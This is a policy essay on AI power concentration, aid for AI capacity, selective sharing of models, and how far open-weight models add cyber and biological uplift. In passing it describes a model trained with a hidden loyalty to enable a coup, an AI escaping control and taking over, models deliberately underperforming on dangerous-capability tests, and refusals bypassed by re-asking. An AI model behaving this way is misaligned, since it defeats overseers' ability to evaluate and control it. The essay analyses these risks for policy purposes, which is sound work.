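There is good evidence that AI development is concentrated. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to the United Nations panel. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. Davidson and colleagues expect the number of frontier developers to shrink, because costs are rising and because governments may merge projects to protect them from spies. They also list reasons to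 expect the number to grow, which they consider weaker. Since 2020 more than twenty groups have trained models near the frontier, compared with four in the two decades before, and DeepSeek showed that a latecomer can catch up cheaply. Open models lag the frontier by six to nine months, which suggests that Davidson and colleagues may have given these reasons too little weight.

The runaway lead is more speculative. Davidson and colleagues cite Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI takes over AI research. If that happened, a company four months ahead would lead by as much as ChatGPT led GPT-2, a much cruder model from three years earlier. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take the danger seriously but report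 several doubts. Even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production, and spies might soon erase any advantage. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence.

Advanced AI might differ from earlier sources of power because it could replace the people whose cooperation a ruler needs. A dictator needs soldiers who will shoot and officials who will carry out orders, and these people sometimes refuse, whereas an army of machines loyal to one person would obey. That loyalty could also be secret. A company's chief executive might have AI researchers train a hidden loyalty into the next model, which would pass it on to its successors until systems with that loyalty were running the armed forces. Controlling part of those forces might be enough to seize power, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

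A coup in the leading AI country could then affect every other country. The coup's leaders might block other countries' AI projects, invent weapons that upset the nuclear balance, or keep their economy growing faster than any other. Rendall and colleagues describe this as a move "from anarchy to hierarchy" in international relations. AI systems might preserve the new rulers' aims indefinitely, even after the rulers died. But Davidson and colleagues note that if the coup leaders controlled only one state, outsiders could stop them from making their rule permanent. This is the best reason in their paper for wanting advanced AI in more than one country.

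Concentration could also be dangerous without a coup. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, includes a scenario in which people hand more and more decisions to tools owned by the two largest AI companies. If one of those companies misjudged a model's safety, much of the world would be exposed to the consequences. Davidson and colleagues add that if a single project were far ahead, nobody outside it would have the expertise to audit its systems. In the worst case Rendall and colleagues describe, the AI escapes control and takes the top position itself.

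Spreading AI to more countries would not stop power from concentrating within each one. Davidson and colleagues think a serious risk of a coup remains even if several companies are equally capable, because executives or heads of state could reserve the best systems for themselves. Their remedies are mostly domestic, such as auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties, buying military AI from several suppliers, and barring any one person from commanding enough of it to seize power. A country with a robot army and weak courts would be one more place where a coup could succeed. Diffusion might therefore lower the chance of a worldwide tyranny but raise the chance of several national ones. That could reduce global catastrophic risk overall, but it would be terrible for the people living under the new tyrannies.

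### The scale of aid

This supports the case for aid only if aid can change who holds power. The Global Fund that Guterres has proposed has a target of $3 billion. Stargate, an American project announced in January 2025, planned to build 20 data centres for $500 billion, or $25 billion each. The entire fund would pay for about an eighth of one data centre. Split equally among a hundred countries, it would give each $30 million. Aid on that scale cannot produce the "comparable AI" that the concentration argument requires. The UN panel thinks developing AI may now take coalitions of countries that pool their money, data, energy, computing power and talent.

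Some aid could even increase concentration. A RAND analysis, cited in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026), found that American models received about 93% of visits to the major language-model sites in August 2025 and Chinese models about 6%. A donor that pays for subscriptions will therefore mostly add customers to the leading companies. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) expect benefit sharing on its present course to reinforce the power of the United States and China. They point to global health, where developing countries have supplied genetic material for research but usually failed to get a fair share of the resulting pandemic products. They are more hopeful about bargaining by big markets, and suggest that India might demand better terms for other countries too.

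Small transfers can still make a country harder to coerce. Computing power in its own region would weaken what the UN panel calls "the coercive power of withdrawing compute support", and skilled testers could tell its government when to use the off switch that Mottley wants. This protection is worth having, but it would not let the country restrain a superpower. Mottley argued in Bridgetown that curbing concentrated power would take governments willing to pass laws and regulate, allAfrica reported.

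Open weights would spread power further than aid, because nobody can withdraw them. But they may be least useful when the danger is greatest. The leader is much more likely to achieve domination if Davidson and colleagues are right about the speed of automated research, and at that speed a model six to nine months behind the frontier would offer little defence.

### Many rough equals

Suppose coalitions succeeded and ten powers held advanced AI of similar strength. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states with no authority above them to race for economic and military advantage, and more states would now be in that race. There would also be more relationships that could go wrong, since two powers form one pair, five form ten, and ten form 45.

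AI makes each pair harder to manage. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capability is harder to count than planes and missiles, and that tests of it are imprecise. Two governments may therefore go to war because each expects to win, for example if one doesn't know that a secret cyberattack has already crippled its forces. A state that thinks it is falling behind may strike early, or hand nuclear launch decisions to machines that react faster than people. Rendall and colleagues are writing about the United States and China, but the same problems could arise in any pair. Rough equality would also be hard to maintain if a small lead in AI can quickly become a large one.

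This is a strong objection to the idea that more AI powers must mean more safety. But it does not show that a monopoly would be safer, because the transition to one could itself be catastrophic. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that if the United States were clearly pulling away, China might have reason to use force while it still could. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says of concentration and wide diffusion that "Neither pattern is automatically safe", since the result depends on institutions and on whether people can contest decisions.

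States might also reduce the fear of domination without becoming equals. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on using AI chips to support international agreements, describes two promises they could make. Major powers could promise that their AI projects will not significantly change the balance of power among them. Or a state could promise that, even if the balance changes, its AI will not threaten other states' sovereignty, in particular by undermining their nuclear deterrents. Barbados has no nuclear deterrent to protect, so it would need a broader version of the second promise, and inspectors it trusts to check that the superpowers keep their word.

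## The case for selective sharing, and what aid programmes transfer today

A third position is that the effect of a transfer on catastrophic risk depends on what is transferred. An app that identifies crop diseases, a warehouse full of chips and the weights of a model with a virologist's skills all count as AI capability, but they probably affect risk differently. Supporters of selective sharing would give the app to anyone, attach conditions to the chips and withhold the model weights.

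Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to judge each technology separately, but mainly to decide what to restrict. Under selective sharing, governments would also be obliged to share the technologies they judge safe. This depends on somebody being able to tell safe transfers from dangerous ones, and on the safe ones being worth having.

### Where to draw the line

Researchers at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and elsewhere have tried to put giving and withholding into one scheme. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, define benefit sharing as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains, and fair access to them, "under conditions of safety". Their framework has three pillars:

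- redistribution of economic gains, for example by sending part of AI companies' profits abroad;
- technology transfer together with capacity building, so that a country receives tools and people who can use them;
- non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities.

The framework also covers what developing countries need in place before they can benefit. Its hardest problem is that technology transfer and non-proliferation often involve the same technology, since a model that helps make medicines may also help make poisons.

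*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay about American strategy, distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power. It suggests that the United States might offer other states money, or monitored access to its best private models, to persuade them to join a coalition for safe AI development. It concedes that the distinction is "fuzzy". Money can buy chips, and a hosted model that writes good code can help engineers build a rival model. What counts as sharing power also changes over time, as defenders fix the flaws that a hacking model can find.

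Some writers apply the same approach to open weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release based on demonstrated safety and the risks of the setting. Developers could publish more capable models under the right conditions, but would withhold or restrict them where there was a credible threat of misuse.

All these schemes depend on reliable tests, which is a serious weakness at present. The United Nations panel's *Preliminary Report* says that companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own models, and that government experts mostly see the test data developers choose to share. A model may also have memorised the answers to a published test, or it may recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly on questions about dangerous abilities. Anyone deciding which models are safe to share could therefore approve a dangerous one, and with open weights the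 mistake would be permanent. Until tests improve, a cautious decision-maker would release only models well below the suspected danger level, so recipients would miss out on some harmless ones.

### Resources, access or money

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) wrote *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The report compares three things a country or company might share: the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and the revenue from those systems. The options differ in how much security risk they carry and how much independence they give the recipient.

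**Resources** include compute, data, skilled people and knowledge of how to train models. They contribute most to what Dennis and colleagues call technological self-determination, a nation's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and interests. A country with its own engineers and rented chips could build a model for a language that American companies neglect, but it could also use them for something its donor strongly opposes. The security risks are correspondingly high, since a malicious group might use the same resources to develop a weapon, and new competitors at the frontier might lead all developers to shorten safety tests. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that if many states have large amounts of compute, they may find it harder to agree on how to use it responsibly.

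Each resource is much less useful without the others, though. Chips are of little use without engineers, and engineers often leave. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there. A gift of chips alone may therefore help its recipient less than hoped and do less harm than its critics fear.

The giver can also keep some control over compute. A cloud company can rent out bare virtual machines, which suit experts designing new kinds of model, or ready-made tools, which suit people who only want to build an application. It can also classify customers' jobs to check that nobody is training a potentially dangerous model. Future chips might have controls built in, although Dennis and colleagues say this needs much more research.

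**Access** can mean an ordinary app, a connection that lets other software send requests to a hosted model, or a set of downloadable weights. All three spare the recipient the cost of developing a model, but their security risks differ greatly. The UN panel judges that a developer has almost no ability to prevent misuse of an open-weight model, and that its ability is "currently insufficient" even with a proprietary one.

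People in poor countries may be unable to afford AI services that are nominally available to them. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. A year's subscription came to at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. Governments could subsidise subscriptions for poorer users. Companies could also charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix does, though customers in rich countries might then disguise their location to get the lower price.

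**Money** poses the smallest direct security risk and leaves the recipient free to spend it on clinics, roads or AI. But it may do little to help a country take part in developing AI, and it is among the hardest kinds of help to get anyone to provide. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would have AI companies promise in advance to give away a portion of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of world economic output. OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, under which investors' returns above a cap would go to its non-profit parent, but by the time Dennis and colleagues wrote, it reportedly planned to drop the arrangement to attract investors. Governments could instead tax AI profits and raise their foreign aid, but in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income.

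In this comparison, transfers that make a recipient more independent also tend to make it more dangerous, because both effects come from its ability to do things the giver would not approve of. A few transfers are exceptions. For example, a health ministry that learns to test whether a model gives safe advice in Hausa can rely less on the supplier's assurances without becoming noticeably more dangerous.

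### Who can switch it off

The main objection to selective sharing is that, if the safest transfers are those the giver can withdraw, hospitals and tax offices in many countries will depend on a foreign government's goodwill. A supplier can also cut off customers it has no quarrel with, as Anthropic's foreign users found in June 2026.

Dennis and colleagues describe several ways benefit sharing could become coercion. The giver might be generous at first, wait until public services depended on the arrangement, then threaten to revoke access unless the recipient adopted some policy. A powerful state might also restrict a technology that would have spread through ordinary trade, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions and call this sharing. Contracts could forbid a country from developing competing models or require it to use one company's cloud.

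Safety conditions can have the same effect even if the donor is sincere. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states accepted restrictions that made the world safer but preserved an inequality between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. That inequality has become more contentious over time. A monitoring device in a donated chip might prevent a catastrophe, but it would also let a foreign power see what the recipient was doing.

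Supporters can partly answer this by starting with aid that is useful but hard to use as leverage. Dennis and colleagues recommend immediate spending on digital infrastructure and on narrow applications for health, farming and public services. Only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, so an internet connection would help many people there more than a better model would. Infrastructure also gives donors limited leverage, because they can stop funding new cables but cannot easily take back those already laid.

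For more powerful systems, Dennis and colleagues suggest that developers start with controlled access, which need not be permanent, and that frontier states and companies give credible assurances that they will keep their promises. They also want recipients to help design the arrangements. The assurances are the weakest part of the reply, because there is usually no court that can enforce international promises. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge this, and the missed aid targets give potential recipients good reason to be sceptical.

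Recipients might do better to keep substitutes than to rely on promises of continued access. A hospital could use the best hosted model and keep an older open-weight model on its own server, so that if the hosted model were suddenly withdrawn, its service would get worse but not stop. The UN panel notes that open weights also let sensitive data stay in the country. For most medical, educational and office work, a model some months behind the frontier would be an adequate backup.

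This does not help a country that wants a capability because it is powerful, such as the newest tool for finding software flaws. Selective sharing would keep that country dependent for as long as the giver considered the tool dangerous. Supporters have to argue that such capabilities are few and the wait is short, or that preventing mass harm justifies some dependence. They also need to say who decides when the wait is over. If the giver alone decides, it can extend its commercial advantage and call the delay a safety measure.

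### What the programmes pay for

Much of this dispute would matter little in practice if aid programmes mainly helped people use existing AI. The UN panel distinguishes access, which determines who could use a system, from adoption, the process of building it into everyday work. A clinic with a chatbot account has access, and it has adopted AI once its nurses have a routine for using and checking the chatbot's answers. The clinic can do both without learning how to train a model.

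The aid programme with the largest announced total is the AI 10 Billion Initiative, which the African Development Bank and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) launched with partners in Nairobi in February 2026. According to UNDP (2026), it aims to direct $1 billion a year for a decade towards raising productivity in Africa. The sponsors speak of "orchestrating" this money, which they say governments, development banks and private investors already hold. The initiative will begin in five countries and expand to twenty by the end of 2027. In each country, it will look for ways AI could raise productivity, prepare projects for funding and bring investors together.

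UNDP's examples are all uses of AI: spoken advice for farmers in their own languages, payment and credit tools for market traders, maintenance systems for factories, and help with diagnosis and treatment in local clinics. The initiative also covers the energy, data and skills that AI needs, so it may leave behind some general infrastructure. Its $1 billion a year, divided equally among twenty countries, is $50 million each. Dennis and colleagues cite estimates that the compute to train OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million, that the compute for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $191 million, and that a single training run may cost $1 billion by 2027. A $1 billion run would use up the initiative's funding for a year, leaving nothing for staff or data.

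A smaller UNDP project addresses the worry about dependence. *UN to Launch Program to Reduce Countries' Reliance on US AI Technologies* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik summarises an Axios report, describes a pilot with the Swiss DFINITY Foundation. Five countries will try AI applications on specific tasks while keeping control over where their data is stored. One possible task is analysing medical data from 200,000 patients. UNDP will study cost, ease of use and how local governments respond, partly to find out where AI is unsuitable. Control over data is valuable to a government that fears foreign surveillance, but it does not by itself give that government control over the model or the knowledge to build one.

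Older donor programmes follow the same pattern. In 2023 Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed £80 million to AI-driven development in Africa. In 2024 the US State Department's Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI promised $100 million for capacity building and wider access. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya, including a Nairobi laboratory to support local organisations that develop AI services. Building a service on someone else's model is skilled work, but it is far from building the model itself.

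The American AI Exports program is trade policy, though its effects may be larger than those of aid. Groups of companies propose packages of hardware and models, and federal agencies can help foreign customers finance them. The founding order set no overall budget. Earlier public finance was very small. Dennis and colleagues report that the US Export-Import Bank authorised nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help countries buy American AI. The program may put a lot of hardware in other countries, but buyers whose package includes an American model have less reason to learn to build their own.

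China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and China launched it a year later. Membership alone does not give a country chips or models, so the transfer will depend on what members agree to share. That might resemble what China offered in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which Dennis and colleagues describe as help with AI infrastructure and access to AI products and services in low- and middle-income countries.

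The regional GPU pools proposed at Bridgetown are different, because compute can be used to train a model as well as to run one. Xinhua reported that participants wanted governments, businesses and philanthropies to provide the pools jointly, but it gave no sum.

| Programme | Sponsors | Sum | Purpose | Main transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 10 Billion Initiative | African Development Bank, UNDP | $1 billion a year for ten years, from public and private investors | Higher productivity in Africa | Adoption, with some skills and infrastructure |
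| UNDP–DFINITY pilot | UNDP, DFINITY Foundation | None reported | AI applications with government control of data | Adoption |
| AI for African development (2023) | Britain, Canada, United States, Gates Foundation, African partners | £80 million | AI-driven economic development | Applications and support for them |
| Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI (2024) | US State Department | $100 million | Capacity building and wider access | Skills and access |
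| Kenya digital programme (2024) | Microsoft, G42 | $1 billion | A stronger digital economy | Infrastructure, skills and local services |
| American AI Exports program | US government and companies | No budget in the founding order | Sales of American systems to allies | Hardware and access, through trade |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China and other members | No figure in the 2025 proposal | International cooperation on AI | Depends on later agreements |
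| Regional GPU pools (proposed) | Governments, businesses, philanthropies | None reported | Basic computing power for every country | Compute |
| Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building (proposed) | United Nations | $3 billion target | AI capacity in developing countries | Undecided mix |

The claim that aid mostly helps countries adopt AI holds up fairly well. The funded donor programmes pay for applications, skills and general infrastructure, and none is meant to train a frontier model. The GPU pools and the Global Fund could go further, but they are still proposals.

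Adoption can still be dangerous. A donor who bought a whole country unrestricted access to a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen would be taking a serious risk, even though the donor would be paying only for use. The finding addresses the concern that aid will create new frontier developers, but it addresses the concern about misuse only when the systems are as harmless as a crop adviser.

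Aid is also a small part of how AI spreads, so a government that controlled aid would leave most of that spread unaffected. Andersson Lipcsey (2024), in *AI Diffusion to Low-Middle Income Countries*, examined three other channels in sixteen countries: trade in goods and components, joint research, and the exchange of knowledge between firms. AI had spread much less in these countries than in the developed comparison countries, though the gap was narrowing. China looked likely to become a crucial source through trade, while the United States had more influence through research and business contacts. The trade data ended in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and the sample left out the poorest countries for lack of data. Even so, the study gives a reason not to use aid budgets as a measure of diffusion.

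### Three routes to AI capacity

The UN panel published a brief on capacity building just before the Bridgetown summit. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the panel named three routes for countries, which are to use existing AI systems, run or adapt openly available models, or build their own. The panel recommended choosing according to the problem, the resources available and national priorities.

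A country can build its own AI without competing with OpenAI. The panel pointed to systems that do a single task, and to language models that a country can adapt at modest cost with an open model, rented compute and carefully chosen local data. It thought data and the rules for managing it had the highest reuse value, although they currently attract the least investment. A good collection of recorded speech in Wolof, for example, can improve both this year's model and its replacement, whereas a chip wears out or becomes obsolete.

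Whichever route a country chooses, the results depend on skills, institutions and working routines as well as technology. The *Preliminary Report* describes a case in India, where AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The programme saved the sight of thousands because an existing network of clinics could treat the people it identified.

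Safeguards work less well in some languages, so countries also need ways to check foreign models for themselves. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* says that tests developed with native speakers let them do this. Such tests are cheap compared with a data centre, and they would also help foreign developers find where their safeguards fail.

The brief supports selective sharing in one important respect. If narrow tools and adapted models deliver most of what a country needs, that country loses less than it might seem when frontier weights are withheld. But adapting a model can weaken its safeguards, as the panel's own *Preliminary Report* warns, so the panel was too optimistic about adaptation when it said that countries could "sidestep many AI risks" while preparing to enjoy the benefits. A team that adapts a model to give farming advice in Amharic might accidentally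 make it more likely to answer questions it used to refuse. This hardly matters with a weak model, but as open models become more capable, the team would need to repeat the safety tests after adapting them, and few countries have people who can do that.

A country that chooses only narrow AI tools is still exposed to the risks of frontier models built elsewhere, because an engineered virus or a worldwide cyberattack would reach it too.

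### How far the exceptions are from the frontier

According to the UN panel's figures for 2025, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China has 15%, and everyone else has 10%. If the other 191 UN members shared that 10% equally, each would have about 0.05%, and the United States would have more than 1,400 times as much as any of them. The real distribution is more unequal because rich countries hold much of the 10%. The figures leave out secret and smaller machines, but their combined computing power would have to be enormous to change the shares much.

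Money alone does not quickly overcome this concentration. At several steps in the supply chain, one company has at least 80% of the world market. ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures the chips, and Nvidia designs most of those used for AI. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. A coalition of governments would therefore have to buy from a few suppliers, some of which are subject to American export law, and hire from companies that pay top researchers more than $1 million a year.

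Large data-centre deals are the clearest exception to the claim that only the use of AI is spreading. In May 2025 G42 and several American companies announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi. Once finished, its hardware would be at or near the frontier, in the same class as the sites where American companies train their best models. But the plan was for G42 to build the cluster and for OpenAI and Oracle to operate it, which would limit the Emirates' control. The Emirates would also need a team able to carry out a frontier training run, and continued access to American chips. Stargate UAE is also a commercial project in a very rich state, so it is weak evidence of what aid does for Malawi.

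National model projects have the opposite mixture, with more local control and far less compute. Swiss public universities released Apertus in September 2025, an open model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb puts the number of calculations in training at six times the parameters times the tokens:

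6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴

Outside estimates put the training compute for GPT-4, released two and a half years before Apertus, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Switzerland, one of the world's richest countries, with its own supercomputer and excellent engineers, therefore used roughly a third of the compute behind a model that was already well short of the frontier. Better methods can make up for some missing compute, but not easily for that much. Apertus did give Switzerland people who have trained a large model from scratch, and their experience is the part of frontier capability that nobody can take away.

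Other national projects don't attempt this. Dennis and colleagues report that India's IndiaAI programme relies heavily on building local applications with open-source models. They note that, in January 2025, companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were pursuing frontier capabilities and might eventually join the leaders. All three countries are wealthy, and none reached this position through development aid.

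The coalitions the UN panel envisages might narrow the gap, and the panel suggests that the proposed Global Fund could help. If donors filled the fund and all $3 billion went to a single model, it could pay for the compute in three training runs at the projected 2027 price. That is conceivable, but it would leave nothing for the schools, data and regulators that most members want, or for the researchers and many smaller experiments that a large run requires.

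The regional GPU pools for students and start-ups could grow year by year and come closer to supporting frontier development without anyone intending it. One customer reserving most of a pool for months would be a better warning sign than the number of countries with accounts, because that customer may be training a large model. Even a thousand universities running small jobs pose little danger of this kind. The pool's operator could watch for jobs above a certain size and ask what they are for, which would leave nearly all other users alone.

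## Whether access in more countries puts dangerous capability in more hands

Spreading AI through aid or trade adds to the risk only if it lets people do harm that they could not have done with models already on the internet. The case against spreading AI assumes that it will, but would-be attackers can already get much of the help that current models offer. On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model yet. From that day a hacker in Lilongwe could download it as freely as one in London, without any government programme.

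Running a model is harder than downloading it. Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro builds, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, far more than a laptop's memory. But an attacker can rent a large machine or pay a hosting company for each request. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that, at developers' advertised prices, a long simulated attack would cost about $46 with the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another, DeepSeek V4-Pro, so few serious criminals would need a subsidy.

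A more basic obstacle is the lack of an internet connection, which affected most people in sub-Saharan Africa in 2023. New internet cables probably give more people the chance to download a dangerous model than any AI programme does, but that is not a good reason to keep people offline.

### How far open models trail the frontier

If the best open models were years behind, access to a frontier model would still give an attacker a great deal. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag as the number of days between the release of an open model's weights and the earlier release of the first publicly available closed model with an equal or better score on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier.

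By 3 December that lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had appeared. The lag falls when somebody publishes a strong open model, then grows by one day each day until the next one. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind on the same date.

Other estimates of the lag are mostly longer, especially for hacking. Two come from the research group Epoch AI. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) averages the general lag since January. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) examines GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The essay *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. The lag was longer on the private tests, so public scores may make open models look more capable than they are.

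| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Public tests; private tests | 4–6 months; 8–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
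| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on hacking for most of 2025, so by its tests open models have caught up somewhat. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives an average general lag of about three months in October 2025, slightly shorter than the figure for 2026. All these estimates start from a closed model's public release, and Raschka points out that its developer may have had the same ability in private for months before then.

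An average can also hide the abilities that matter most. The American and British government AI testing institutes examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot released its weights. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model scored 32% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. But 41 of the tasks involved Chrome's JavaScript engine, and Kimi K3 never achieved the hardest outcome, which was to make the engine run code of the attacker's choosing. The best comparison models did so in 20 of those tasks on average. An attacker who needed that ability would have gained a lot from a closed model with its safeguards off, which is how the institutes tested the American ones.

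An account with a hosted model gives an attacker little except convenience if an open model can already do the same task, and it lets the provider watch how the attacker uses the model. But only the best closed models can do a few things, and for those an account could give an attacker several months' head start if the safeguards failed. That head start is the main risk when a government widens access to hosted models.

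### What models add in biology

To measure uplift, researchers need a comparison group that does the same work without AI. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran the most realistic trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 novices a series of practical laboratory tasks that together stood in for work with viruses. They randomly assigned the novices to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone.

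In the trial of 153 people, 5.2% of the group with AI completed the main sequence of tasks (about four people), against 6.6% of the group without it (about five). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a tenfold increase in success but weak evidence against a doubling.

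Anthropic found a larger effect in a test that scored written plans. According to its 2025 system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4, people drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had the model, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%.

The two results are compatible, because a good plan doesn't give anyone steady hands or the experience to notice that a culture has died. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that real attacks also depend on materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how. These probably still limit a novice more than access to AI does. A trained biologist already has the practical skill and may have the equipment, so help with planning could matter more. Neither experiment tested trained biologists.

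Both experiments also used models from 2025, which are much less capable than current ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts under Yoshua Bengio, notes that several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. That uncertainty is a sensible reason for caution with a weapon that might kill millions, but it doesn't show how much the models help novices. A government deciding whether to subsidise chatbots has no trial of current models to consult.

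### What models add in cyberattacks

A model can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, so its user may need little skill. Most tests therefore measure what the model can do, with no human comparison group. AISI gave models 70 separate tasks, ranging from some a data analyst might manage to others that require over ten years of security experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

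AISI also tested models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model less than seven months older. The simulated network had no defenders and did not penalise models for setting off alarms, so it was easier to attack than a well-run bank's network.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that had not yet reached users. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular reports a similar strength in Kimi K3, which was particularly good at adapting published attacks to new settings and turning partial access into a complete attack.

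Built-in refusals did little to prevent this. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes declined a task, but AISI got around this by asking again. The two governments' institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

The uplift for an unskilled hacker is therefore large, and it is available to anyone who can pay for an open model. How much extra damage has followed is less clear. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 reported attacks since 2023 in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected, including 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out part of the attack itself, rather than only assisting a person, in 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases. Some of the rise may come from better reporting, and the database warns that it counts only attacks that somebody noticed and wrote up.

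Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* compares polls from June and September 2026 and finds no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced one. But three months is a short time, and a poll of the public would miss most espionage. A flood of newly disclosed critical flaws, which some people called "Black October", then led Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, to write *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). Lambert thought that the cyber risks of AI had begun to materialise, but also that the strain on emergency responders looked like "the system working". A disclosed flaw gives attackers an opportunity, and how many of them use it depends partly on how fast defenders repair it.

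### How much a developer can leave out

Much of this dispute would disappear if a developer could publish a model's weights without its dangerous abilities. Moonshot tried something like that with Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had risen steadily during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage of trial-and-error learning. It removed both and kept ordinary programming tasks.

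Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Each had to build working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software, with three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, version without the cuts | 90.5% |
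| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. But the uncut version had gained 57.2 points over Kimi K3, and the cuts removed only 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. Most of the ability to attack software seems to come from being good at software, which is also what customers want.

The benefit to the world was smaller still, because attackers can choose which model to use. If Moonshot had released the uncut version, the best open model on Moonshot's test would have solved 90.5% of the tasks. Attackers can still use DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which solves 85.7%, so Moonshot's cuts lowered the best score available to them by 4.8 points. If DeepSeek had made similar cuts, the reduction might have been larger.

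Moonshot said it aimed only to keep open weights from extending the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of this risk, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. A delay gives defenders time to prepare but does not reduce what the model can do once its weights are released.

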